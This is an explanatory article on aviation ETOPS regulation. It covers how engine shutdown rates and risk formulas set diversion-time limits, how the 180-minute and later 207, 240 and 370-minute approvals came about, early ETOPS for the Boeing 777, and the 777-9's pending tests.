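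The calculation therefore gives little support for a tenfold cut, which would reduce the estimated risk a hundredfold. China made a better argument when it complained that some new engines had many shutdowns while staying within the limits. If most engines have a shutdown rate of 0.005 or less, one at 0.02 has at least four times the rate of most others, yet it does not exceed a threshold of 0.02. As of August 2026 the FAA had kept its thresholds for aircraft approval at 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

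### What counts as a shutdown

EASA counts every engine shutdown between the take-off decision speed (the speed above which the crew normally continue the take-off) and touchdown, whether the cause is a mechanical failure, ice, a bird or the crew's own decision. It does not count an engine that stops and immediately relights automatically, or one that loses power but keeps running.

Some of the shutdowns that do count were unnecessary. In a Boeing patent application, *ETOPS IFSD Risk Calculator*, Heinzerling (2012) analysed 62 shutdowns on one aircraft type from mid-2005 to mid-2008. Of the 23 in cruise, five involved engines that the crew could have restarted and used normally. A false warning of a fire or a clogged oil filter can cause such a shutdown. A crew with only one engine left would be much less likely to shut it down over a doubtful warning, so counting these events makes the surviving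 engine look less reliable than it is.

The shutdown count can also miss failing engines. Defense Daily, reporting on the American working group's proposals, noted that a crew can throttle a failing engine back to idle instead of shutting it down, which keeps it out of the statistics even though it produces very little thrust. The article suggested tracking a second rate that would include engines at idle. It called throttling back prevalent but gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much the second rate would differ. Regulators do see some of these cases, because both EASA and the FAA require manufacturers to report losses of thrust that did not end in a shutdown.

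### Do engines fail at a constant rate?

Heinzerling's data include 62 engine shutdowns over 15.4 million engine-hours, an overall rate of 0.004 per 1,000 engine-hours. The shutdowns were concentrated in climb, which accounted for half of them but only about 20 minutes of an average five-hour flight.

| Phase of flight | Shutdowns | Rate per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 31 | 0.030 |
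| Cruise | 23 | 0.0018 |
| Descent | 8 | 0.0063 |

The cruise rate is 0.44 times the overall rate, close to the 0.5 that EASA assumes. These more recent data support that assumption but cover only one aircraft type.

There is much less evidence for the surviving engine's failure rate. Heinzerling assumes that this engine fails at twice the normal cruise rate, whereas EASA assumes four times, and reports that engine manufacturers put the true multiple close to one. If the manufacturers are right, EASA's formula overstates the risk about fourfold.

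Heinzerling also argues that the lack of any such double failure supports the lower figure, but this is weak evidence. Even if each of the 62 shutdowns had led to three hours of flight on one engine, the total would be only 186 hours. At four times the cruise rate, a surviving engine would stop about once in 140,000 hours, so we would expect no second failures whether the multiple is one or four.

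Heinzerling divides the flight into five phases and adds up the risk from each, rather than averaging over the whole flight, and also allows for the chance of restarting the first engine. For a 9.1-hour flight with a 180-minute limit, this method gives a total risk of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shutdowns that begin in the short climb account for nearly 30 percent of that risk, but EASA's formula has no separate term for climb.

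EASA's formula gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the same flight and overall shutdown rate, so the two methods differ by a factor of three or four. Boeing had a commercial interest in showing that the risk was low, and the application states that the calculator should encourage regulators to allow longer diversions. But most of the safety margin comes from the engines' low shutdown rate and would exist under either method. According to Heinzerling, regulators were using about a dozen such equations, most of which do not appear in the regulations because everyone understood they were rough.

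### Are the failures independent?

Like the FAA's 1985 target, EASA's targets cover only independent failures, and EASA acknowledges that propulsion accidents have mostly had other causes. It lists engines that burst and throw out debris, common-cause failures, engine failures that crews then mishandled, and other human errors. It argues that most of these dangers are not specific to ETOPS.

Defense Daily published statistician Pierre Sprey's attempt to measure what the formula leaves out. With a shutdown rate of 0.02, a three-hour diversion and what appears to be an eight-hour flight, the chance of two independent shutdowns came to 1.9 in 100 million. The article said the risk would be 1,668 times higher if one shutdown in every 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine. That multiple is a mistake, because it matches a shared cause in one shutdown out of 10. For one in 1,000,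 the same method gives a risk about 18 times higher.

At the cruise shutdown rate in EASA's example, one engine or the other stops about once in 100,000 flight hours. If one in 10,000 of those shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the second engine, this would add 10⁻⁹ per hour to the probability of losing both engines, as much as the entire target for independent failures.

No fleet has enough shutdowns to rule out such a small fraction. Even if none of Heinzerling's 62 shutdowns had shared a cause with a failure of the other engine, the true fraction could be as high as about one in 20, at 95 percent confidence.

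Halving the engine shutdown rate cuts the risk of independent double failures to a quarter, but it only halves the risk of double failures from a shared cause, assuming the fraction of shared causes stays the same. As engines become more reliable, shared causes, which the formula does not cover, therefore make up more of the remaining risk. A shorter diversion limit may not help much. If bad fuel stops both engines within minutes, it makes little difference whether the planned diversion was two hours or five, unless an airport is within gliding distance. With a slow oil leak on both engines, a shorter diversion might get the aircraft down before the second engine stops.

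Regulators deal with shared causes of engine failure through other rules, such as the ban on one technician doing the same job on both engines. These rules probably improve safety more than another small reduction in the shutdown rate would, but the formula does not account for them.

### What a fleet average can hide

A new engine has few flight hours, so its average failure rate can be misleading. Under the US rule, the FAA still normally asks for 250,000 engine-hours of service, as it did in 1985. EASA normally asks for 100,000 for a new engine and 50,000 for one derived from an existing design, plus 12 months in service.

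An engine with a true rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would average one shutdown in 100,000 hours. An engine with twice that rate would still have a 41 percent chance of having no more than one shutdown in that time, and so of appearing to meet the 0.01 target. Over 250,000 hours, the chance of appearing to meet it, with no more than two shutdowns, would fall to 12 percent. A sound engine could also appear to miss the target if it had two or three shutdowns by chance.

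EASA looks at what caused each shutdown as well as the overall rate. It warns that a high rate early in an engine's life may reflect a single shutdown, and that exceeding the target does not automatically lead to a design change or a lower diversion-time limit. One serious event can also justify action even when the average rate is good.

Averages also hide differences between airlines. Suppose that airlines with good maintenance fly nine tenths of a fleet's hours at a rate of 0.005, and others fly the remaining tenth at 0.055. The fleet average is 0.01, which is on target. But risk rises with the square of the rate, so the poorly maintained aircraft have about 30 times the risk that the average implies, and the whole fleet has more than three times. Real differences may well be smaller, but you can still tell little about any one airline's engines from a good world average.

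## What evidence raised the limit to 180 minutes, and could testing replace it?

When the FAA began allowing twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985, it had little experience of such flights. By the end of 1988 it had seen enough of them to allow 180 minutes. Less than two years later, Boeing was planning to get the 180-minute limit for an aircraft that had not yet flown.

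### The first 13,000 flights

In May 1985 Boeing started collecting worldwide reports of incidents involving the 767's main systems, such as electrical power, hydraulics, pressurisation and navigation. By the end of 1986, according to DeSantis, there had been 13,000 ETOPS flights and 25 reported events. Crews turned back or diverted in 21 of these events and continued to their destinations in the other four. Six of the 25 happened in the ETOPS portion of the flight, the part more than 60 minutes from an airport.

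That is about one diversion or turn-back in every 620 flights, and one event during the ETOPS portion in every 2,200. The record was far too short to measure the risk of losing both engines. If the flights averaged eight hours, they totaled 104,000 hours, about a thousandth of the 100 million hours in the FAA's target. Even at 100 times the target risk, there would have been a 90 percent chance of no double failure on any of the flights.

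The record was more useful for finding what went wrong on ordinary flights. An FAA official admitted to being "a little surprised" by how often engines had trouble in the first six months. Three times, maintenance problems left engines short of oil and crews had to shut them down. In one case, mechanics had not tightened an accessory on a gearbox. Such a mistake could affect both engines, a risk the FAA's target left out.

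From September 1985 to May 1987, no Pratt & Whitney JT9D-7R4 engine shut down during the ETOPS portion of a 767 flight, and General Electric's engines had never done so. A fairly ordinary engine could have matched this record. If each of the 13,000 flights spent 90 minutes in the ETOPS portion, the engines ran there for a total of 39,000 engine-hours. An engine with an overall shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours, and half that in cruise, would average about one shutdown in that time and have a 38 percent chance of none.

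Shutdowns on non-ETOPS flights give a better idea of the engines' reliability. General Electric's CF6-80A had shut down 27 times on such flights. Jerald Davis, of the FAA's flight standards office, said in 1987 that no combination of engine and airframe had reached a million engine-hours. If all 27 shutdowns were on 767s, the engine's rate since entering service was above 0.027 per 1,000 engine-hours. That was low enough for 120 minutes, but higher than the 0.02 the FAA would later require for 180.

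### Why airlines wanted another hour

A 120-minute limit still ruled out flights from the US mainland to Hawaii and some routes to South America from Europe, Africa and Australia. On the North Atlantic, a flight needed three alternates along the way. Northern routes depended on Keflavik in Iceland and Sondre Stromfjord in Greenland, and when bad weather closed those airports, aircraft had to take a longer route farther south.

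Supporters also argued that a longer limit would be safer because a crew could bypass a nearby airport with poor weather and land at a better one farther away. This is true for a sick passenger or a minor fault, but less clearly so after an engine failure, when a longer flight gives the other engine more time to fail. Even under a shorter limit, a crew could choose a more distant airport in an emergency if the aircraft had enough fuel, but with a longer limit the airline would have planned for that airport and checked its forecast.

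Boeing and Pratt & Whitney sent the FAA data to support a 180-minute limit. Davis thought the airlines were doing a good job but wanted a longer record that included more airlines.

### The MIT review

MIT's Flight Transportation Laboratory reviewed ETOPS at the request of the FAA's administrator and finished its report in April 1987. In it, Simpson and Ausrotas noted that there was already general agreement that some of the new rules should cover all long-range aircraft, since engine failure is only one of the emergencies that can force an early landing.

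They criticized how regulators had set the limits. According to DeSantis, they found no clear statement of how anyone was assessing the risk. ICAO's study group had produced two risk models, but these lacked "rigor or detail". Without a stated method, an outsider could not check whether the evidence justified a 120-minute limit.

Simpson and Ausrotas also objected to setting the limit in still-air minutes, because a strong headwind could make the actual diversion at least 20 percent longer. A 120-minute diversion at 420 knots, for example, would take 144 minutes against a 70-knot headwind. Yet the FAA's requirement for cargo-fire suppression made no allowance for wind. They warned that lawyers looking for carelessness after an accident would find this inconsistency hard to excuse.

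Their third complaint was that the FAA did not require airlines to make test flights on one engine. Some airlines had made such flights voluntarily and found problems that needed fixing. Simpson and Ausrotas thought it odd that passengers might be aboard the first time a crew flew an approved diversion procedure.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, asked for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA resisted at first, then released it in April 1988, a year after MIT finished it.

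### The 1988 circular

In January 1988 three 767s diverted within four days. Two were TWA flights from Europe whose crews had each shut down an engine, one after an oil-filter warning and the other because the oil was too hot. They landed in Goose Bay and Montreal. The third was a domestic flight that landed in Kansas City after one of its engines surged repeatedly.

The following month the new head of the FAA, Allan McArtor, nevertheless told his staff to finish work on a 180-minute rule by the autumn. The trade magazine Aviation Week & Space Technology wrote that manufacturers eager for new markets had put strong pressure on the agency.

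The FAA issued the rule, Advisory Circular 120-42A, on 30 December 1988. According to the FAA's later summary, a combination of aircraft and engine still normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before a first approval. To get 180 minutes, it also needed a shutdown rate no higher than 0.02 and a year in 120-minute service. The airline also needed a year of its own 120-minute flights.

An engine with a true shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours would average five shutdowns in 250,000 hours. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 would average 12.5, and would have only a 1.5 percent chance of having five or fewer. The required hours were therefore enough to distinguish an engine fit for 180 minutes from one that barely qualified for 120. They were less reliable when the rates were closer, since an engine with a true rate of 0.03 would still have a 24 percent chance of appearing to meet the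 0.02 limit.

The FAA listed the fixes for past engine shutdowns in the aircraft's configuration, maintenance and procedures (CMP) document. If the aircraft depended on its auxiliary power unit, the unit had to start after hours in the cold at high altitude. Extending fire suppression to three hours cost about $20,000 per 767.

The circular addressed some of MIT's criticisms by using a risk model to connect the shutdown rate to the diversion time, but it continued to measure that time in still air.

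### The record after 1988

American Airlines made a validation flight from Dallas to Hawaii in January 1989, and by April it had the first 180-minute operational approval. Its 767-200s had a shutdown rate of 0.019, just under the limit, and its 767-300s had recorded no shutdowns.

By 1990, airlines were making more than 4,000 ETOPS flights a month with 767s alone. In 1992, ETOPS flights made up a third of all North Atlantic crossings. Both major Canadian airlines had shutdown rates below 0.01. The FAA reported in its 2007 rule that worldwide ETOPS traffic had grown from fewer than 1,000 flights a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while shutdown rates had fallen to less than half their 1980s level.

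Some of this improvement would have happened anyway as manufacturers built better engines, but ETOPS maintenance probably helped. United Airlines used the same practices on its four-engine 747s, which did not need ETOPS approval, and reported far fewer shutdowns. This is useful evidence because United improved without changing the type of aircraft, although it comes from the airline's own account. Much of the work was simple. Pratt & Whitney encouraged airlines to look for frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts, all of which had caused shutdowns on ETOPS aircraft.

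Airlines also had a financial reason to do this work. At a 1991 seminar, airline staff estimated that an in-flight shutdown cost $850,000 on average, more than the roughly $639,000 in annual profit from a typical airliner.

### An aircraft without a service record

Boeing launched the 777 in October 1990. Its main rivals, the three-engine McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and the four-engine Airbus A340, could cross the Pacific as soon as an airline took delivery. The 777 had only two engines, so under the 1988 circular it would first have had to build up 250,000 engine-hours on shorter routes. A fleet of 34 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, would need about a year to reach that total. An airline would also have needed one year of experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes and two years before flying 180-minute ones.

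Airlines did not want to buy a long-range aircraft and wait two years to use its range. Pratt & Whitney had already lost an order from Qantas because its PW4000 engine was about a year short of the hours needed for ETOPS.

Boeing proposed early ETOPS for the 777, meaning approval for 180-minute diversions before the aircraft entered service. The FAA had already considered two such proposals from engine makers. Neither engine met expectations, although one had a very low shutdown rate at first.

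Engine makers had generally waited for airline service to expose an engine's problems before fixing them. Boeing wanted the 777's engines to be reliable from the start. It set a limit on the shutdown rate and assigned each component a maximum share of that limit. It also built a $370 million laboratory to test the aircraft's systems.

Tony Broderick, a senior FAA official, told a Boeing symposium in 1989 that the agency would keep an open mind about whether testing could replace service experience. But he pointed out that service experience also gave the FAA confidence in an airline's maintenance, dispatch and crew training. Boeing's own tests could not show how well an airline would maintain the aircraft.

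### What Boeing had to do instead

The general design standards had no procedure for approving a new aircraft for ETOPS, so the FAA wrote extra requirements for the 777 alone. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) replaced the service record with five elements:

- Boeing had to design the engines and their installation to prevent shutdowns. The existing standards only required that the aircraft could fly on safely after one.
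- It had to identify what had gone wrong on its earlier aircraft, including parts from outside suppliers, and explain how the 777 would avoid the same problems.
- It had to test those solutions and any technology that was new to the company, and put the engines and the complete aircraft through long trials.
- The failures in flight testing had to be similar in type and frequency to those on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
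- Boeing had to track every problem that could affect the safety of ETOPS flights, and install a proven fix before approval. The tracking had to continue for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service.

The FAA considered none of these sufficient alone. Together, they allowed the 250,000 hours to come after approval instead of before it. Passengers would be aboard during those hours, so a fault the tests had missed could now appear on a long ocean flight. In return, Boeing had to search much harder for such faults before delivery.

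A board of FAA specialists would review the results. If a problem that caused a shutdown or endangered a diversion required a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or grant a shorter diversion time until Boeing proved its solution worked.

### The 3,000-cycle and 1,000-flight tests

A cycle is the equivalent of one flight, in which the engine starts, runs up to take-off power, cruises and stops. Repeated heating and cooling wears out many parts faster than steady running does. One engine of each type offered on the 777, fitted with its casing and accessories, had to complete 3,000 cycles on the ground. An aircraft making three flights a day would take almost three years to make that many. The auxiliary power unit also had to complete 3,000 cycles.

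Then, for each type of engine, one complete aircraft had to make at least 1,000 flights simulating airline service. For at least 500 of these it had to carry a heavily used engine, either the one from the 3,000-cycle test or a similar one, because a ground test cannot reproduce the conditions at high altitude. Mechanics had to follow the published maintenance manuals, which let the FAA look for mistakes in the manuals as well as in the aircraft. Afterwards, engineers would take apart and inspect the 3,000-cycle engine.

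The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because 99 percent of the problems that caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared by then. It concluded that the tests would reveal "virtually all" potential causes of a shutdown.

This conclusion was too strong. The earlier problems had appeared in whole fleets, with many engines each building up cycles. A single test engine will probably reveal a fault that affects every engine, but if a manufacturing defect affects one engine in 20, there is a 95 percent chance that the test engine doesn't have it, and running that engine longer won't reveal it. The special conditions required a programme to find manufacturing and maintenance problems, but the 3,000-cycle test was poorly suited to finding rare ones.

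New technology left a similar gap. One organisation that commented on the draft argued that studying past problems would be of little use for a design with no predecessor. The FAA replied that some lessons are general, such as making it impossible to connect two parts the wrong way round, and that Boeing would have to test new technology anyway. The reply is reasonable, but engineers can only test for problems they think of. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787, another aircraft designed from the start for ETOPS, after its new lithium-ion batteries failed in 2013.

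### Could the tests measure reliability?

Another comment on the FAA's draft was that ETOPS requires engines to be more reliable than any test programme can measure. By spring 1995, the 777 test fleet had flown about 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. An engine that just met the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would average 0.12 shutdowns in that time. An engine ten times worse would average 1.2, but would still have a 30 percent chance of no shutdowns.

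The FAA agreed that the tests could not produce a meaningful shutdown rate, and left the numerical limit out of the special conditions. It still trusted the tests because, it argued, most unreliability on earlier aircraft had come from basic design or manufacturing faults that longer testing could have found. Random failures had played only a small part. Aircraft with many design problems during certification had also generally had more problems in service.

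If the FAA was right about this, testing could replace much of the service record. A design fault that will eventually stop many engines should show up in one engine that runs long enough, and fixing it lowers the shutdown rate for the whole fleet. But with random failures there may be nothing to fix, and only a large number of hours will show how often they happen. The FAA based its argument on past experience with other engines and published no figures showing how closely problems in testing were linked to problems in service.

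### The A320's bad start

The same commenter argued that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180-minute ETOPS from the day they entered service. The FAA cited the Airbus A320 in reply. Of the completely new twins that had entered service since the programme began, it was the only one then flying ETOPS.

At first sight, the A320 supports the commenter. Four months after it entered service, its CFM56-5 engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14, seven times the 0.02 limit for 180 minutes. The rate did not fall to 0.02 until month 16. Airbus and the engine maker seem to have needed more than a year to make the engines reliable.

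But the A320 fleet had only two shutdowns in its first two years. A single shutdown in about 7,100 engine-hours gives a rate of 0.14. That shutdown stayed in the 12-month average while airlines took delivery of more A320s and the total hours grew. By the time it dropped out of the average, the rate was below 0.02, though the engines could have been equally reliable throughout.

An engine with a true rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours has a 13 percent chance of at least one shutdown in 7,100 hours, so the A320's early figure could have been bad luck. Conversely, an engine with a true rate of 0.2, ten times the limit, has a 24 percent chance of running the same hours without a shutdown. This may explain why the earlier engine disappointed the FAA after a promising start.

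The FAA went further and said the figures "clearly" showed that the A320's engines had been highly reliable when the aircraft was certified. The figures are consistent with that claim, but two shutdowns are too few to prove it. One reliable aircraft also doesn't show that the next will be as reliable, particularly when the 777 needed the most powerful engines ever built for an airliner.

### Pilots, passengers and Airbus

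Many objections to early ETOPS were about this lack of experience. Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who chaired an airline passengers' association, said that no amount of testing could replace everyday service. Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot, asked why anyone would take a brand-new aircraft to its limits when they could fly it well within them until they had found the faults.

Wagner's question is a good one because caution would have done passengers little harm. Airlines could still have flown the 777 on shorter routes while its record grew. Caution would mainly have hurt Boeing, which would have lost orders, and airlines, which would have had to keep flying less efficient aircraft on long routes.

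Bob Reich, a United pilot on the ALPA committee following the plan, called it "a pure marketing ploy" in April 1991. But a few weeks later he wrote in the Seattle Times that, although it was unclear whether Boeing would succeed, aiming for early ETOPS would make certification more thorough and the 777 a far better aircraft.

Other critics still objected to ETOPS itself, as the British pilots' representative had before it began. *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990) quotes the safety analyst Robert Besco, who argued that the failure of one system should not force an aircraft to operate under emergency conditions. Better test results could not resolve this objection, because a twin that loses an engine has to divert, however rare such failures are.

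Airbus opposed Boeing's plan, which threatened sales of the A340. It had already worried in 1988 that one or two frightening diversions could turn the press and the public against ETOPS. Airbus twins were also flying ETOPS routes, so the company could suffer if another manufacturer's aircraft damaged confidence in them. DeSantis finds it ironic that the A320, another Airbus, helped persuade the FAA to approve Boeing's plan.

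### Approval in 1995

The 777 test programme had made more than 1,600 flights by spring 1995, with roughly twice the flight hours of the 757 or 767 programmes. DeSantis reports that early ETOPS added nine months to certification and that FAA staff spent 120,000 hours on the 777, about three times as many as on any other aircraft.

The tests included eight 180-minute diversions on one engine, a total of 24 hours, which was as much diversion time as the 767 had accumulated in its first five years of ETOPS. They addressed MIT's complaint that crews might fly a diversion for the first time with passengers aboard. The diversions could show whether the generators, the cooling and the crew's procedures worked for three hours continuously. They provided almost no information about how often the remaining engine would fail, since even an unreliable engine will usually run for 24 hours.

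United Airlines, the first customer, flew 90 of the 1,000 flights itself as a simulated airline operation. It finished them on 3 May 1995, according to Norris, who covered the programme for Flight International. These flights partly answered Broderick's concern about the airline's own readiness. But the team knew the FAA was watching, and 90 flights are weaker evidence than a year of ordinary maintenance.

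The FAA approved the Pratt & Whitney version of the 777 for 180 minutes at the end of May, and United began passenger flights in June. United stayed within 120 minutes for the first few months to reassure its pilots.

### Europe's slower start

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) agreed that testing could replace some, but not all, of the service record. They were willing to approve the 777 for 120 minutes when it entered service. For 180 minutes, they wanted 20,000 engine-hours of service with the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines, which came from existing designs, and 50,000 with General Electric's all-new GE90.

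One organisation that commented on the FAA's special conditions had proposed the same two figures. The FAA rejected the distinction because the industry had never agreed on what made an engine new. It argued that every jet engine is in some sense derived from earlier ones. Even if that is true, some engines could still be less familiar than others.

Europe's extra hours could reveal a very unreliable engine. If the GE90's true shutdown rate were 0.1 per 1,000 hours, five times the limit, it would average five shutdowns in 50,000 hours and almost certainly have at least one. In 20,000 hours, it would have a 14 percent chance of having none. Neither total was enough to confirm a rate of 0.02, because even an engine with twice that rate would have a 14 percent chance of running for 50,000 hours without a shutdown.

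The longer wait was probably more useful for exposing what Boeing's tests could not reproduce well, such as variation between engines and the work of ordinary mechanics. It also kept the aircraft within two hours of an airport in the meantime. British Airways lost little from the delay at first, because by May 1995 it no longer planned to begin with ETOPS routes.

### The 777-9

The FAA's 2007 rule moved early ETOPS from a special arrangement for one aircraft into the general regulations, including the duty to report, track and fix problems after entry into service. Boeing is now preparing the 777-9, a larger 777 with new General Electric GE9X engines, for its own ETOPS tests.

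As of July, the 777-9 test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours over about 1,700 flights and half of the planned certification testing was complete, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). The FAA had not yet authorised the ETOPS tests. The aircraft that will fly them made its first flight, which lasted about three hours, on 24 July, according to Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026). Boeing will also use it for function and reliability testing, which checks that a new design works dependably in everyday use.

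These tests come near the end of the programme. The 1994 conditions gave a good reason for this order, since they required Boeing to test the design it intended to certify. If engineers change an engine part after a long endurance trial, the trial doesn't show how the new part will perform.

By July, the 777-9 fleet had flown 4,800 hours, considerably more than the original 777 fleet had by spring 1995. But that is only 9,600 engine-hours, and the traditional service record would be 26 times as long. An engine with several times the permitted shutdown rate could run for 9,600 hours without a shutdown, so the FAA will again have to rely mainly on the design, the tests and the correction of each problem.

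Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in May that the company expected to finish flight testing by the end of 2026, except for ETOPS. Aviation A2Z's *Boeing 777X Clears Major FAA Milestone* (2026) reports that he expected most customers to want the ETOPS tests finished first. Without ETOPS approval for the aircraft, US rules would keep a 777-9 within 75 minutes of an airport, which would waste much of its range.

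In June, Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* reported that the date of the tests was still unknown but would not affect deliveries, which Boeing planned to begin in 2027. The schedule has since become less certain. In September, *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* (Dexter, 2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, said that testing would run into 2027 and blamed the GE9X engines. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay.

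## How far has the limit been extended since, and how is an approval withdrawn?

The 180-minute limit opened most of the world's routes to twin-engine aircraft. According to the FAA's 2008 guidance, the main gaps were the far south of the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, a small part of the South Pacific, Antarctica, and the Arctic in some winter weather. Regulators filled these gaps in stages, starting with small extensions for particular oceans.

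### Fifteen percent more

In 1988 the FAA dropped the 15 percent extension that had let some airlines plan for 138 minutes, because it expected the new 180-minute limit to make the extension unnecessary. It brought the option back in 1994 for the North Atlantic, where the extra 18 minutes gave twin-engine aircraft access to all the established tracks. The option is no longer limited to the North Atlantic, and under the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121*, the regulation that sets out each level of approval, an airline approved for 120 minutes may use 138 on individual flights that need it.

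In February 1999 the Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, asked for the 180-minute limit to be extended by 15 percent, to 207 minutes. At 420 knots, the extra 27 minutes adds 189 nautical miles. The airlines wanted the extension for the Boeing 777 and would use it mainly in the North Pacific, where flights depend on a few airports in Alaska, the Aleutian Islands and eastern Russia.

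The weather at these airports is often poor. If no airport within 180 minutes of the northern route had a good enough forecast to serve as an ETOPS alternate, the flight had to take a more southerly route, farther from all of these airports. With a 207-minute limit, the flight could stay on the northern route and name a more distant airport as its alternate.

The FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) describes a United Airlines study of more than a year of weather at these airports. When forecasts for the nearer airports fell short of the stricter standard for ETOPS alternates, the actual weather at the expected arrival time was good enough to begin an approach. A flight planned at 207 minutes could therefore be closer to a usable airport than one planned at 180. The study found that airlines would need the longer limit for 10 to 15 percent of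 departures, mostly night flights from Japan to the United States.

The FAA agreed in January 2000, but only for the North Pacific and with several conditions:

- The airline already had 180-minute approval, and the flight could not meet the 180-minute limit that day.
- Forecasts for the nearer airports had to suggest that a crew could at least begin an approach.
- Time-limited systems had to last 222 minutes, which is the diversion time plus 15 minutes.
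- The fuel gauges, auxiliary power unit, automatic throttle and satellite communications all had to be working at departure.
- The airline had to record why it used the longer limit each time and keep the records for at least three months.

With these conditions, the FAA's safety argument was fairly convincing for bad weather. It is weaker under the current regulation, which also allows 207 minutes when volcanic activity or a political or military problem rules out the nearer airports. A crew can't count on landing at an airport covered in ash. The regulation also drops the earlier condition about forecasts at the nearer airports.

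### Objections to 207 minutes

The FAA received 44 comments on the proposal, and 12 opposed it. The Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, thought the proposal would in effect lower weather standards for diversion airports. The FAA replied that the standards had not changed. That was true of the airport named in the plan, but the FAA based its safety argument on nearer airports that had failed those standards.

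The union and Airbus also saw no need for a longer limit. The union pointed out that only flights between South America and New Zealand needed more than three hours, and suspected that the aim was to help Boeing sell the 777 as a replacement for older three- and four-engine aircraft. The FAA denied that marketing influenced its decision. It also noted that most of the comments supported the change, but this does little to answer the union's objection, since many came from companies that stood to gain.

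Both opponents feared that a longer limit would make some remote airports redundant and cause them to close. The FAA thought this unlikely because about 90 percent of flights would still use the 180-minute limit. It added that aircraft need these airports regardless of how many engines they have. In Boeing's data, engine shutdowns accounted for less than 10 percent of diversions by its ETOPS twins.

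The European aerospace industry's association objected to the proposed engine standard, a shutdown rate of 0.019 per 1,000 engine-hours, which was barely stricter than the existing 0.02. The FAA accepted 0.019 and pointed to the 777's actual rate of 0.007. Under EASA's formula, a 207-minute limit at the 777's rate carries about a seventh of the risk of a 180-minute limit at 0.02. The objection was still reasonable, because a later aircraft might only just meet the standard.

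Airbus had more success when it repeated the MIT review's criticism that the requirements for time-limited systems ignored wind. In 2000 the FAA refused to change them, but in 2007 it changed them for most flights beyond 180 minutes, except those using the 207-minute extension.

### The 2007 rule

Several opponents and supporters of the 207-minute limit agreed that ETOPS had become too important to govern through advisory circulars and policy letters. Every US ETOPS flight was still formally an exception to the 60-minute rule of 1953. In June 2000 the FAA asked an advisory committee to turn the guidance into regulations and to develop standards for longer diversions.

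A working group of more than 50 people from airlines, manufacturers, unions, regulators and groups representing accident victims' families spent two years drafting the rule. The FAA published the draft almost unchanged in November 2003 and issued the final rule in January 2007. The rule put the aircraft standards, the airlines' duties and the manufacturers' reporting duties into law.

The rule also covered passenger aircraft with three or four engines. Their operators and manufacturers argued that 35 years of safe flying had shown the rule was unnecessary for these aircraft. In response, the FAA cited a Boeing study of a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour flight. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into the flight, the aircraft could not reach its origin or destination at 10,000 feet.

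A safe record is weak evidence about this danger because aircraft rarely lose cabin pressure. The FAA put the chance at between one in 10 million and one in a million per flight hour. Even at the higher rate, it would happen during those 5.25 hours on only about one in 190,000 such flights. Whether the aircraft then had somewhere to land would depend on the route.

As concessions on cost, the FAA gave airlines six years to fit longer-lasting fire suppression to the larger aircraft and required ETOPS certification only for those built more than eight years after the rule took effect. It estimated the total cost at $20.9 million over 16 years.

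For twins, the rule allowed limits beyond 180 minutes but tied them to regions. These are the main conditions, which still applied in August 2026:

| Limit | Where airlines may use it | When they may use it | Experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 minutes | North Pacific | Only on flights with no ETOPS alternate within 180 minutes | Existing 180-minute approval |
| 240 minutes | Arctic, area north of the North Pacific routes, and Pacific north of the equator | Only on flights with no ETOPS alternate within 180 minutes | Existing 180-minute approval |
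| 240 minutes | South Atlantic, Indian Ocean, and much of the South Pacific | Whenever the route needs it | Existing 180-minute approval |
| Beyond 240 minutes | The same southern oceans and Antarctica | Only between named pairs of cities | 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 |

Both the 180-minute approval and the 12 months at 240 minutes must be for the same combination of airframe and engine. By 2008, airlines were getting most new approvals for up to 180 minutes through an accelerated process that did not require experience with that combination. They cannot skip the 24 months for the longest limits, which is sensible because crews flying across the far south have very few places to divert.

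### From 240 minutes to 370

The FAA set a threshold of 0.01 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for aircraft approvals beyond 180 minutes. It wanted engines reliable enough that other equipment, such as fire suppression, would determine the longest diversion. Under EASA's formula, a 20-hour flight with a 370-minute limit and a shutdown rate of 0.01 has less than half the risk of the same flight with a 180-minute limit and a rate of 0.02.

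In December 2011, Boeing (2011) announced that the FAA had approved several versions of the 777 for 330 minutes. Earlier that month, Air New Zealand had made the first flight with a 240-minute limit, from Los Angeles to Auckland. The first flight with a 330-minute limit came four years later, on 1 December 2015, when Air New Zealand flew a 777-200ER from Auckland to Buenos Aires in about 12 hours (Boeing, 2015).

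EASA approved the Airbus A350-900 for 180 minutes as standard, with options for 300 and 370, as Van Wagenen (2014) reported that October in *EASA Certifies A350 XWB for Up To 370 Minute ETOPS*. It was the first new type to get a limit beyond 180 minutes before entering service. Because its engines had no airline service record, the same doubts applied as with the 777's early approval, but the permitted diversion was now up to twice as long.

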